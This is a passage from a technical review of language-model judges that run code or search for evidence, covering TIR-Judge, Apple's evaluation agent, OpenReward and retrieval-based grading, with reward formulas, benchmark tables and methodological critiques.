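*R*c is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. *R*t is 1 if every program runs without an error and the judge uses no more than three. *R*f is 1 if the output follows the required format. The bracket **1**[…] equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. A correct verdict earns 1 if the code and format are both valid and 0.1 otherwise, while a wrong verdict always earns 0.

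Here are five invented outputs for the first iodine pair, in which answer A is correct. The advantages come from the GRPO formula given earlier.

| Output | Use of code | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computes the remaining activity and gets 59.8 | A | 1 | +1.22 |
| 2 | Tests both answers' figures against the formula | A | 1 | +1.22 |
| 3 | Writes a program that crashes, fixes it and gets 59.8 | A | 0.1 | −0.67 |
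| 4 | Runs nothing and finds B "more confident" | B | 0 | −0.88 |
| 5 | Runs a valid program with the wrong half-life | B | 0 | −0.88 |

Output 3 reached the right verdict by fixing its own mistake, yet training discourages it almost as strongly as the wrong verdicts. If the other four outputs had all been wrong, its advantage would have been +2. The 0.1 therefore matters mostly early in training, when clean and correct outputs are rare. Later, the reward trains the judge to write code that works the first time.

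The reward doesn't require the judge to run any code. On questions about safety or general helpfulness, Xu and colleagues give the full reward only if the judge does not use a tool, so an output without code must be able to pass the code condition. A lucky guess can therefore still earn the full reward, as with J1 and RRM.

Xu and colleagues also mask the interpreter's output, which means they leave it out of the training loss. Because the output is part of the text, the judge would otherwise be trained to predict "59.8" as if it had written the number. The judge still learns when to run a program and how to use the result.

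About four fifths of the roughly 26,000 training examples concern mathematics, code, other reasoning or instructions that a program can check. The rest are ordinary chat and safety questions. Judges trained on only one kind of question did poorly on the others.

### Training with and without a teacher

Base models are often poor at writing code for a judging task, and Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. For one, TIR-Judge-Distill, they collected about 10,000 outputs from Gemini 2.5 Flash with code execution, kept only those with correct verdicts, and trained the small model to imitate them before reinforcement learning.

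TIR-Judge-Zero has no teacher and goes through a cycle instead:

1. Reinforcement learning turns the original model into a first judge.
2. That judge writes four outputs for each training prompt.
3. A filter keeps outputs with a correct verdict, valid format and error-free code. If several remain for a prompt, it keeps one, preferring short outputs with few tool calls.
4. The original model learns to imitate the outputs that remain.
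5. Reinforcement learning continues from this improved starting point, and the cycle repeats.

Step 4 goes back to the original model, and each round gives that model better examples to copy. Filtering and imitation without reinforcement learning gave only modest gains. With 4 billion parameters, the version trained without a teacher did better on JudgeBench than the distilled version (73.7% against 70.5%), and with 8 billion the two did about equally well (72.0% against 72.6%).

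### Prompted and trained tool use on JudgeBench

Xu and colleagues compared three conditions: a model without tools, the same model with a Python interpreter and instructions to use it, and the model after TIR-Judge training. The table gives percent accuracy on JudgeBench's GPT-4o pairs. Each judge saw both answers together, in one random order.

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | All |
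|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no tools | 56.2 | 70.1 | 69.1 | 70.7 | 63.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted to use tools | 60.8 | 62.9 | 72.7 | 58.5 | 63.0 |
| TIR-Judge-Zero 4B | 65.4 | 76.3 | 85.5 | 82.9 | 73.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, no tools | 65.4 | 67.0 | 75.0 | 66.3 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted to use tools | 64.1 | 63.9 | 78.2 | 61.0 | 65.9 |
| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B | 66.0 | 75.3 | 81.8 | 73.2 | 72.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no tools | 70.1 | 72.4 | 85.7 | 88.1 | 75.4 |
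| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to use tools | 67.5 | 71.4 | 89.3 | 88.1 | 74.6 |

Prompting the three models to use tools lowered their total scores slightly, by amounts well within sampling error. In all three, mathematics scores rose by three to four points, or about two pairs, and reasoning scores fell. On coding, both Qwen models did worse with the interpreter and Gemini did no better, even though running the program seems the obvious check.

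Gemini's result may be partly due to the set-up, since Xu and colleagues report that it sometimes kept calling the interpreter until it reached the turn limit and never gave a proper verdict. On the correctness part of PPE, the larger benchmark used to test J1, tools raised Gemini's average from 74.8% to 78.0%. Over half of that gain came from IFEval, a set of instructions whose requirements a program can check, where Gemini's score rose from 75.0% to 84.0%. Prompted tool use can therefore help a capable model when the task suits code, but JudgeBench contains few such tasks.

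Training had a much larger effect. TIR-Judge-Zero 4B got 34 more of the 346 pairs right than Qwen3-4B, a gain of 9.8 points. (The total of 346 is inferred from the published percentages for the 4B judges, which match whole numbers of pairs only if each category is one pair short.) If exactly one of the two judges was right on 30% of pairs, the margin of error is about ±5.7 points, so the improvement is clear. The 8B judge gained 4.5 points, which could be chance.

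Fourteen of the 4B judge's 34 extra pairs were knowledge questions, and a Python interpreter can't look up a statute or a half-life. Some of those pairs need a calculation, but the gain on them also suggests that the training did more than teach the model to use a tool.

### Separating the tool from the training

As a control, Xu and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning on the same data with code execution turned off. The version with tools did better on mathematics, code, exam questions and checkable instructions, but slightly worse on chat and safety. The results appear in a bar chart without numerical values and cover PPE and parts of RM-Bench, but not JudgeBench. The control shows that the interpreter adds something beyond training, but it doesn't show how much of the 9.8 points on JudgeBench came from each.

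The separate parts of PPE give a better idea of where the tool matters. The table shows the 8B results, in percent.

| Part of PPE | Qwen3-8B, no tools | Qwen3-8B, prompted to use tools | TIR-Judge-Zero 8B | Gain from no tools to TIR-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 73.8 | 72.0 | 76.6 | 2.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 57.3 | 56.0 | 58.5 | 1.2 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 80.2 | 85.2 | 94.0 | 13.8 |
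| MBPP-Plus (short programs) | 57.8 | 54.3 | 68.8 | 11.0 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 58.4 | 60.8 | 80.8 | 22.4 |

The three large gains are all on tasks where a program can do most of the checking. J1-8B, which was trained without tools, instead gained more on MMLU-Pro than on MATH or MBPP-Plus. The two judges differ in base model and training data, and TIR-Judge was trained on more mathematics and code, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tools either. But TIR-Judge's largest gain is on counting words and letters, which we wouldn't expect if the interpreter did nothing.

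The 4B results are harder to interpret. TIR-Judge-Zero 4B gained 26.7 points on GPQA, but only because Qwen3-4B started at 35.0%, well below the 50% that guessing would give. It probably scored so low because it often failed to give a valid verdict. Xu and colleagues found that formatting errors were rare before training, but they counted these errors only for the 8B model. Some of the 4B judge's improvement, perhaps including some on JudgeBench, may come from learning to give valid verdicts.

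Better code also explains part of the improvement. Syntax errors fell from 4.95% for the prompted Qwen3-8B to 1.20% for TIR-Judge-Zero 8B. But most of the prompted model's programs already ran, and its average on PPE was still ten points lower, so the larger difference is probably in what the judges chose to test and how they used the results.

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) isolates the effect of execution more directly, though it tests problem solving rather than judging. The researchers let a model complete one step of a long problem with code and left the working program and its output in view. They then turned off execution for the next step and allowed up to three revisions. The model gained little from the program and the revisions when it could not run code. In another test, a reasoning model with 30 billion parameters often needed only one tool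 call, while one with 4 billion needed several rounds of running and correcting code. If that is also true of judging, TIR-Judge's limit of three calls may hold back its smaller version.

### Compared with judges that only reason

The tests above compare tool use with fairly short reasoning, because Xu and colleagues left Qwen3's long-reasoning mode off. Comparing TIR-Judge with RRM and RM-R1, which reason at length without tools, is a better test of whether tools help more than reasoning. Xu and colleagues ran several versions of both in the same way as TIR-Judge, showing each pair in one random order.

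| Judge | Tools | IFBench | CodeJudgeBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge-Zero 4B | Python | 70.3 | 70.8 | 73.7 |
| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B | Python | 68.9 | 69.3 | 72.0 |
| RRM-7B | None | 60.1 | 63.4 | 67.0 |
| RM-R1-7B | None | 56.6 | 63.2 | 67.7 |
| RM-R1-14B | None | 58.6 | 65.5 | 76.2 |
| RRM-32B | None | 60.8 | 76.3 | 76.0 |
| RM-R1-32B | None | 60.4 | 65.8 | 78.4 |

(The RM-R1 judges here are the versions built on DeepSeek's distilled models.)

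TIR-Judge has a large advantage on IFBench, which tests whether answers follow instructions with several constraints. Its 4B version beat RRM-32B by 9.5 points. Making a text-only judge larger evidently doesn't help much on this task, since RM-R1 gained only about four points between 7 and 32 billion parameters. TIR-Judge also trained on over 3,000 examples with checkable instructions, which probably helped.

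Size made up for the lack of tools on JudgeBench, where both TIR-Judge versions beat the 7B text-only judges but scored below the 14B and 32B ones. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) describes CodeJudgeBench as pairs of good and bad responses for writing code, repairing it and writing unit tests. RRM-32B had the highest score on this benchmark without running any code, while RM-R1-32B scored below both TIR-Judge versions.

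A code interpreter can therefore give a small judge some of the benefit of a larger model, at least on mathematics and formal constraints. These comparisons all use models from 2025, though. Qwen3.5-4B, a later model of the same size as the smaller TIR-Judge, scored 81.2% without tools in Cao and colleagues' test, which also included the pairs written by Claude. Newer base models can probably do some of what the interpreter did for Qwen3-4B.

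### Apple's evaluation agent

Developers can also build tool use into a fixed procedure. Findeis and colleagues did this at Apple with GPT-4o and other existing models. Their "evaluation agent" first prompts a language model with a set question about each answer, such as whether it contains mathematics that may benefit from checking. If so, the corresponding tool runs on each answer separately. The model then receives both answers and the tools' conclusions and chooses between the answers. If no tool seems useful, the system uses an ordinary judge instead.

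The coding tool uses OpenAI's code interpreter, which can write its own tests, run them in several steps and report a conclusion. The mathematics tool uses the same interpreter with a special prompt, because the general coding tool worked poorly on mathematics in early trials. The third tool is the web-based fact-checker described earlier.

Findeis and colleagues tested the coding tool on 310 competition problems from APPS, a set of programming tasks. They paired each existing correct solution with a program by GPT-4 that failed the problem's tests. GPT-3.5-Turbo chose the correct program 31% of the time without tools and 71% with the agent. GPT-4o with the ArenaHard prompt, which asks for the judge's own answer first, improved from 38% to 72% with the agent.

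The gains of 34 to 40 points are measured from starting scores far below chance. The ordinary judges chose the correct program 26–42% of the time, evidently because they preferred GPT-4's style. Reversing every verdict of the worst judge would have given 74%, more than either agent scored. The APPS result is still good evidence that running code helped, since the agent had no labels to teach it that programs in GPT-4's style were more often wrong. But the 21 or 22 points by which it beat guessing are a fairer measure of how well it recognizes correct programs.

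The agent still chose the wrong program in more than a quarter of the pairs. It doesn't have the official tests, so it has to write its own. If GPT-4's program is wrong but passes all of the agent's tests, it will seem correct.

On mathematics, the results depended heavily on the problems. Findeis and colleagues collected 116 school-level problems from GSM8K that GPT-4o couldn't solve and paired each correct answer with GPT-4o's wrong one. The agents scored only around 56%, and with so few pairs the margin of error is about ±9 points, so they could have been doing no better than random guessing. GPT-4o with the ArenaHard prompt and no tools beat every agent. The agents did run their tools, and fell back on an ordinary judge in only 0.3% of cases. Two of the 116 labels were wrong, too few to explain the result.

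More likely, GPT-4o misread these problems. School word problems need little arithmetic, so a model that fails them has often set up the wrong calculation. If GPT-4o then writes a program to check its answer, it may repeat that calculation, and the program will return the same wrong answer, as in the second iodine pair.

The agent did much better on RewardMATH, a set of 483 mathematics problems with correct and incorrect solutions. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy with two prompts.

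| Prompt | No tools (%) | With the agent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "Choose the better answer" | 75.4 | 92.8 |
| ArenaHard (write an answer first) | 87.9 | 92.6 |

The judge with tools scored 17 points higher than the judge with the simple prompt, but better instructions alone added more than 12 points, so the tools' advantage over a well-instructed judge was under five. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the agent suits RewardMATH because the problems are hard, but GPT-4o judged 88% of them correctly without tools. The results fit a simpler explanation, in which code prevents slips on problems that GPT-4o can approach correctly but helps little with the others.

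Tools also lowered accuracy on easy pairs. On HumanEval, a set of simple programming tasks, GPT-4-class judges already scored above 97%, which left little room for improvement, and the agent reduced accuracy by up to nine points. Findeis and colleagues suspect that the code interpreter adds noise.

The fixed procedure mattered as much as the tools. When Findeis and colleagues simply gave GPT-4o a code interpreter and web search, it did no better than without them on any of four datasets, including APPS and the GSM8K problems. This lack of improvement agrees with Xu and colleagues' results for Qwen and Gemini on JudgeBench. With the ArenaHard prompt, GPT-4o with tools also often gave no readable verdict. A developer can address these problems by training the judge, as with TIR-Judge, or by deciding in advance when each tool runs and how its output is used.

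### Why a survey found no general advantage

In their survey of judges that gather evidence or make separate checks, which they call "agentic", You and colleagues compared five such systems with three text-only reasoning judges. They found no uniform advantage for the agentic ones. The five systems work quite differently:

- TIR-Judge learns to write and run code.
- Agentic Reward Modeling combines the score of an ordinary reward model with checks of correctness, which it plans first and then carries out, partly with code.
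- VerifiAgent checks whether an answer is complete and consistent, then chooses a tool to match the type of reasoning.
- Multi-Agent Verification asks several verifiers about different aspects of an answer and adds up their approvals. The verifiers don't discuss the answer with each other.
- Themis is a fine-tuned reward model that can call tools such as a calculator, a search engine or a code interpreter.

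You et al. took some scores from the original papers and ran the published code to get the missing ones. The next table shows their JudgeBench scores beside related scores from Xu et al.

| Judge | Models used | Source of the score | JudgeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge, as the survey lists it | Given as 8B | You and colleagues | 66.7 |
| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B, pairwise | Qwen3-8B | Xu and colleagues | 72.0 |
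| Qwen3-8B, no tools | Qwen3-8B | Xu and colleagues | 67.5 |
| Agentic Reward Modeling | ArmoRM, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | You and colleagues | 51.9 |
| Agentic Reward Modeling | ArmoRM, Qwen3-8B | Xu and colleagues | 59.4 |
| VerifiAgent | Qwen3-8B | You and colleagues | 45.5 |
| Multi-Agent Verification | Qwen3-8B | You and colleagues | 44.8 |
| Themis | Themis-7B | You and colleagues | 51.1 |
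| RM-R1-7B | DeepSeek-distilled 7B | Both | 67.7 |
| RRM-7B | DeepSeek-distilled 7B | Both | 67.0 |
| Think-RM 7B | Think-RM 7B | Both | 64.6 |

The survey by You and colleagues lists the JudgeBench scores of a different version of TIR-Judge under the 8B model. It gives 71.8% on mathematics, 70.7% on coding, 60.8% on knowledge, 71.7% on reasoning and 66.7% overall. In Xu and colleagues' detailed results, all five figures belong to the distilled 4B judge that scores one answer at a time. The survey's RewardBench and RM-Bench scores for TIR-Judge come from the 8B judge that compares two answers and was trained without a teacher, which scored 72.0% on JudgeBench.

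The correction changes one conclusion of the survey by You et al., that strong text-only judges match or slightly surpass the best agentic judge on JudgeBench. With the correct score, TIR-Judge leads RM-R1-7B by 4.3 points instead of trailing it by one. A difference of that size on about 350 pairs could be due to chance. The lead also depends on how the judge evaluates answers, because the 8B TIR-Judge that scores answers separately got 67.5%, about the same as RM-R1-7B.

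The broader finding that agentic judges have no uniform advantage doesn't depend on this row, because the other four systems score far below the text-only judges. But their scores are weak evidence against tools, since the base models differ so much. Agentic Reward Modeling rose from 51.9% to 59.4% when Xu and colleagues replaced its older language models with Qwen3-8B. RM-R1 and RRM started from models that had already learned to reason at length.

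Comparing systems built on the same model is more informative, and less favorable to the untrained systems. Qwen3-8B scored 67.5% when asked only to choose between the answers. With the same model, Agentic Reward Modeling scored eight points lower, and VerifiAgent and Multi-Agent Verification scored more than 20 points lower, so the extra procedures seem to have made the judge worse.

Some of that loss may come from the scoring. A score of 45% is below chance for a judge that always picks a winner, but not for a system that often rates both answers the same. Adding up a few approvals will often produce a tie, and You and colleagues don't explain how their reruns counted ties. The set of pairs may differ too. VerifiAgent's four category scores average to 45.5% only if each category is weighted by its share of all 620 JudgeBench pairs. Those include the harder pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet,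 whereas Xu and colleagues used only the GPT-4o pairs.

Agentic Reward Modeling helped on instructions that programs can check. With Qwen3-8B, it scored 73.0% on these instructions in PPE, against 58.4% for the model alone, but it lost four points on MATH. TIR-Judge also gained on IFEval, but with training it gained in mathematics too.

Themis has performed at chance in two tests. Findeis and colleagues got 48.0–49.5% from it on their own datasets, though they say their set-up may have been at fault. Its code tool needs unit tests for each problem, which ordinary pairs of answers don't include, so it can't be used on most of the comparisons developers want judged.

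### Tools when the evidence is outside the text

You et al. point out that pairs like JudgeBench's test only part of what an agentic judge can do. The judge sees both answers, and on many pairs careful reasoning is enough to find the error. Tools should matter more when the judge has to check something the text doesn't fully record, such as whether an AI agent saved a file in the right folder.

October 2026 results on such tasks still depend strongly on the model. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tests whether judges can tell if an agent completed a long task on a computer. GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy, which gives successful and failed tasks equal weight, was 68.6% when it judged the record of the task directly and 80.9% when it could inspect the record with tools through OpenAI's Codex. Qwen 3.6 27B's fell from 77.6% to 70.4% with a similar program, OpenCode. The two programs differ in more than tool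 access, including in how they manage long records, so neither change measures the effect of tools alone.

More reasoning doesn't reliably make a judge better at using tools. In *AJ-Bench* (2026), which tests judges that can interact with the environment an agent worked in, GPT-5-mini generally did better at medium reasoning effort than at low, but high effort didn't consistently improve it further. DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse with its reasoning mode on than with it off. On JudgeBench, by contrast, o3-mini improved with each increase in effort when it judged without tools. A judge with tools also has to decide what to inspect and interpret the results, and longer reasoning seems to help less with those tasks than with finding an error in a written solution.

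## Does searching for evidence help on questions of fact?

In early 2025, judges that reasoned at length still failed many of JudgeBench's knowledge pairs, probably in part because they lacked the facts. Search usually raises accuracy on questions of fact, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. In Apple's experiment, a better prompt without search gave GPT-4o most of the gain that search did. The highest published score, 91%, comes from a test whose labels record how each answer was written, not whether it is correct.

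### Checking one claim at a time

Apple's evaluation agent searches by a fixed procedure. Its fact-checking tool is based on the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), which Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2024 to rate single long answers. Findeis and colleagues adapted it to compare two answers. A language model splits each answer into individual claims, searches the web for each claim up to three times by default, and then uses the findings on both answers to pick the better one.

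The original SAFE also discards statements that are irrelevant to the question. Findeis and colleagues left this step out because they consider every false statement relevant in a comparison. The model decides in the last step which statements matter most.

In the second version of the iodine pair, a search contradicts answer B's half-life. Few web pages will mention the two figures that B derives from it, 3.33 half-lives and about 80 megabecquerels, so the model has to work out for itself that both are wrong. The procedure is therefore better at checking an answer's starting facts than the conclusions based on them.

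### Apple's pairs with planted errors

Findeis and colleagues tested the tool on 100 questions from LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long factual answers. GPT-4o-mini wrote two answers to each question, most of them about five sentences long. The researchers then planted one to three errors, such as a wrong name, number or date, in one of the two answers and tried to leave its style unchanged. They corrected any obvious errors they noticed in the other answer.

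The table shows how often GPT-4o picked the answer without planted errors.

| Prompt | No search (%) | With fact-checking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "Choose the better answer" | 63 | 81 |
| ArenaHard (write an answer first) | 78 | 80 |

With the plain prompt, fact-checking added 18 points. Telling GPT-4o to write its own answer first added 15 points without any search, and adding fact-checking to that prompt gained only two more. On 100 pairs, a two-point difference could easily be chance. If exactly one of the two judges, with or without fact-checking, was right on 15% of the pairs, the margin of error on their difference would be about ±8 points.

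GPT-4o therefore seems to have known most of the facts it needed. With the plain prompt it probably didn't check the answers closely, and writing its own answer gave it something to compare them with. The same model also wrote both answers, at a setting that produces little variation, so a planted error often shows up as a disagreement between two similar texts. In one pair about the Leaning Tower of Pisa, one answer gives the tower nine stories and the other eight, so a judge that notices the difference only has to recall how many stories the tower has.

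The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether search helps when the judge doesn't know the fact, which is when it should help most. It does show that fact-checking can make up for a poor prompt.

Neither version with search got above 81%, and some of the remaining errors may come from the pairs themselves. The answer that correctly gives the tower eight stories also dates the last bell to 1377, although the tower received its largest bell in 1655. If a fact-checker finds errors in both answers, the verdict depends on how the model weighs them.

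The fixed procedure appears to matter here too, since giving GPT-4o search and code tools without it did not notably improve its judgments of the LongFact pairs. Findeis and colleagues also tried the evaluation agent on 400 pairs of short answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. Ordinary judges already did well on these pairs, and the agent did only slightly better.

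### A judge that learns what to look up

The alternative is to train a judge to decide for itself when to search and what to search for. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. At each step, their judge reads the question *q*, the answers *x*₁ and *x*₂ and any evidence it has already found. It then either chooses a search tool *t* and writes a query, or gives its verdict *y*. The tool's result *e* joins the text before the next step:

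(*q*, *x*₁, *x*₂) → *t*₁ → *e*₁ → *t*₂ → *e*₂ → … → *y*

OpenReward has three search tools, which cover a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, scientific papers, and PubMed, a database of medical research. The judge's instructions encourage it to search, but tell it to stop searching after two failed attempts and decide with what it has.

On the second iodine pair, a trained judge of this kind could look up only the half-life, on which the answers disagree, though nothing guarantees that it will. SAFE would also check every statement on which the answers agree, even though those statements can't affect the choice.

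OpenReward is trained with GRPO, like most of the reasoning judges. Its reward depends on the verdict and on the choice of tool:

*R* = *R*v + sign(*R*v) · *λ* · *R*tool

*R*v is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. *R*tool is 1 if the judge picked a suitable tool and 0 if it didn't. The sign function is 1 when *R*v is positive and 0 otherwise, so the judge gets no reward for picking a suitable tool if its verdict is wrong. With *λ* at 0.5, the reward for a correct verdict is 1.5 with a suitable tool and 1 without one.

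Suppose the judge produces five outputs for a pair. Two reach the correct verdict with the right tool, one reaches it without searching, and two are wrong. If an output without a search earns no tool reward, the rewards are 1.5, 1.5, 1, 0 and 0, and the GRPO formula gives advantages of +1.03, +1.03, +0.29, −1.18 and −1.18. Training then favors a correct verdict without a search, but less strongly than one with a search.

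If all five verdicts are correct and three of the outputs used the right tool, those three get +0.82 and the other two get −1.22. The judge therefore learns to search even on pairs it always judges correctly. Hu and colleagues added the tool reward because a judge trained on verdicts alone learned to avoid searching. Doubling *λ* made no statistically significant difference to accuracy.

### How much does OpenReward's 91% prove?

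Hu and colleagues generated pairs of long factual answers, each with a known winner, without human labels. They had a language model write a question from a document, such as a Wikipedia passage or a scientific paper. A model then answered the question twice, once with the document and once without, and the answer written with the document counts as the better one. This gave over 27,000 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs, with answers averaging about 600 tokens.

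The table shows percent accuracy on the test pairs. "Prompted" means the researchers gave an existing model search results without training it to search.

| Judge | Search | Wikipedia | Scientific | Medical | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Number of pairs* | | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | |
| GPT-4o | None | 70.0 | 48.2 | 44.0 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 76.4 | 58.6 | 53.4 | 62.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | None | 74.6 | 49.2 | 51.1 | 58.3 |
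| Claude Opus 4.1 | Prompted | 75.6 | 56.1 | 58.0 | 63.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | None | 75.0 | 46.0 | 33.0 | 51.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Prompted | 77.0 | 48.0 | 34.0 | 53.0 |
| RM-R1 7B | None | 55.4 | 54.8 | 52.3 | 54.2 |
| RM-R1 7B, trained further on OpenReward's pairs | None | 66.0 | 73.0 | 65.0 | 68.0 |
| OpenReward 4B | Trained | 81.0 | 82.4 | 82.6 | 82.0 |
| OpenReward 7B | Trained | 93.0 | 90.0 | 91.0 | 91.3 |

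The most useful comparison is between the last version of RM-R1 and OpenReward 7B. Both were built on Qwen2.5-7B and trained on the same pairs, but only OpenReward could search. Training on the pairs raised RM-R1's score by about 14 points, and OpenReward scored another 23 points higher. Chance can't explain a 23-point gap on 2,000 pairs. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because RM-R1 had also had earlier training of its own, but search very probably accounts for much of the gap.

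It is less clear what the judges learned to recognize. Hu and colleagues assumed that an answer written with the document is accurate and that one written without it is usually incomplete or contains invented details, but they did not separately check whether each answer was correct. A model can answer many questions correctly from memory, so both answers in a pair may be correct.

The medical scores suggest that this is a real problem. DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the labeled winner only 33% of the time (±3 points or so), which means it usually preferred the answers written from memory. If the labels tracked correctness, a strong model with no relevant knowledge should have scored about 50%. The answers from memory may have been broader and more complete than those based on a single paper, or they may have been wrong but written in a style that DeepSeek-V3.1 favored. We can't tell from the labels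 alone which explanation is right.

Some pairs also contain clues unrelated to correctness. One question is about a method for sorting French literary texts by genre. The first answer opens by saying that the provided information doesn't discuss the topic, then continues from general knowledge. The second mentions a 2014 research competition, a detail that probably came from the source paper. A judge could learn to reject answers that open with such a disclaimer and accept answers that include such details, without checking any facts. These clues may explain part of RM-R1's gain from training on these pairs.

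Search may provide a stronger clue. The questions come from Wikipedia passages and research papers, and OpenReward's tools search the same kinds of sources. If the index holds the document behind a question, the judge can retrieve it and pick the answer that matches it. This is a legitimate use of evidence, and Krumdick and colleagues' judges similarly did better when given an expert's solution. But in ordinary use, the right document may not be in the index, or several documents may disagree. Rerunning the test without the source documents would show how much of the 91% depends on finding them.

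Hu and colleagues also had three volunteers rate the judgments on 30 cases from each of five datasets, using a scale from 1 to 3. For factual accuracy, OpenReward's judgments averaged 2.83, compared with 2.47 for DeepSeek-V3.1's and 1.73 for RM-R1's. This is some evidence that OpenReward's verdicts are better grounded, but the sample is small and people often miss factual errors.

OpenReward's advantage is smaller on tests that other researchers built. Hu and colleagues report that it scored 77.7% on RewardBench, compared with 68.3% for RM-R1 7B and 78.5% for RRM-7B. Xu and colleagues report higher scores for those two models, 85.2% for RM-R1 7B and 82.2% for RRM-7B. If both groups scored RewardBench the same way, OpenReward trails both models. RewardBench mostly doesn't test obscure facts, so this result isn't evidence against using search on questions of fact, but it also doesn't support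 the claim that OpenReward is a better judge in general.

An example in the OpenReward paper also shows that a search can have little influence on the verdict. The judge compared two answers about foreign influences on Romanian culture. It searched Wikipedia and found material on Slavic influences that agreed with the first answer, but it chose that answer mainly for being more detailed. The search confirmed part of the first answer and found no error in the second.

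### Short answers with a known key

Judges' verdicts on short factual answers are easier to check. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) took 2,000 questions from each of four datasets with reference answers. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 70B answered the questions, and four open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters judged whether each answer was correct. The judges saw one answer at a time, so they couldn't benefit from guessing between two alternatives.

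Their search is simpler than the two designs above. The system enters the question into a web search engine and adds the titles and short extracts of the top results to the judge's prompt. This raised accuracy in every setting. The largest gain was 44 points, on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and works. That judge must have started at 56% or lower, so it could evidently verify very little from memory.

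This is the clearest evidence that search supplies missing facts, but the conditions favored search. The judges were small models, so they had more to look up than a leading model would. A short question about one fact also makes a good search query. Many of JudgeBench's knowledge questions describe a situation and require the judge to apply a rule to it, so searching for them is less likely to return the answer.

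Badshah and colleagues also propose searching only when the judge is unsure. The system accepts the judge's first verdict if the judge's uncertainty about it, *U*₁, is at or below a threshold *t*₁. Otherwise, the judge searches and gives a second verdict, which the system accepts if the judge's new uncertainty, *U*₂, is at or below *t*₂. If the judge is still too unsure, the system gives no verdict and leaves the case for a person.

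They choose the two thresholds using examples with known labels. For each pair of thresholds, they count the accepted verdicts and the errors among them, and calculate an upper limit on the true error rate at a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%. They pick the pair that accepts the most verdicts while keeping this limit below a target. Suppose the target is 20%. If 80 of 500 accepted verdicts are wrong, the upper limit is about 19% and the pair qualifies. If 90 are wrong, the limit is about 21% and the pair doesn't qualify, even though the observed error rate is 18%.

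With a 20% target, Qwen3-14B settled about 45% of the TriviaQA questions without searching. The statistical guarantee strictly applies to thresholds fixed in advance. Trying many pairs and keeping the best one weakens it, so Badshah and colleagues also report a stricter version that corrects for this. Both versions hold only for questions like those in the labeled examples.

### Why running code doesn't supply facts

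A code interpreter lets a judge calculate exactly, but gives it no new information about the world. Xu and colleagues' tests of their code-running judges on the benchmark RewardBench 2 (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) show the difference. In most of the benchmark's categories, a judge must pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. The table gives some of the results, in percent.

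| Judge | Mathematics | Factuality |
|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B (runs code) | 84.1 | 64.8 |
| TIR-Judge-Zero 4B (runs code) | 86.4 | 59.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.2 | 82.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 74.9 | 82.7 |
| GPT-4o | 62.3 | 56.8 |

TIR-Judge-Zero 8B beats GPT-4.1 by 19 points on mathematics but trails it by 18 on factuality, where it scores 64.8% to GPT-4.1's 82.9%. The factuality gap looks larger than it would in pairwise comparisons because the judge must pick the right answer from four. If a judge's chances of preferring the right answer to each of the three wrong ones were independent, these scores would correspond to winning 87% and 94% of pairwise comparisons. TIR-Judge would still be wrong about twice as often.

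Malik and colleagues report that a Skywork scalar reward model with only eight billion parameters scores 84.6% on factuality, slightly higher than GPT-4.1 on the same benchmark. The Skywork model uses no tools and writes no reasoning. A small model can therefore do well on these questions without search or an unusually large store of facts, which complicates the obvious explanation that GPT-4.1 knows more.

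Training data is probably one reason. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from five base models with seven or eight billion parameters, using two collections of preferences. Models trained on one collection scored 8.5 to 12.9 points higher on factuality than those trained on the other, depending on the base model. A model can learn from this kind of preference data what false answers tend to look like, but it is unlikely to learn that many specific facts from it.

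The way Malik and colleagues built the factuality set makes this plausible. They collected ordinary answers from various models, along with answers from models told to make subtle factual errors. Two language models then judged each answer, and the researchers kept its label only if both agreed. Some of the errors are easy to spot without looking anything up, such as an invented "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes in cricket. The answers marked as correct could also contain errors that both labeling models missed.

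The comparison with GPT-4.1 therefore supports only the conclusion that training a small judge to run code did not make it a leading judge of facts, although it did make it a leading judge of mathematics.

### Evidence that is weak or contradictory

A judge that finds a relevant page still has to assess how reliable it is. In Apple's evaluation agent, one language model both runs the searches and reads the results, and nothing else checks the pages. If several websites repeat the same mistaken figure, the agent may well accept it.

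Long arguments are harder for judges to check. In *LRBench and Judge-R1*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) assembled more than 100,000 cases from medicine, law and academic reviewing, labeled for violations of six principles, including factual consistency, logical correctness and groundedness. Strong AI judges had trouble finding subtle errors in these long texts. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train Judge-R1 to search over several turns before deciding, and it consistently outperformed judges that answer in a single turn. Judge-R1 has both search and extra turns to reason in, which those judges lack, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the evidence.

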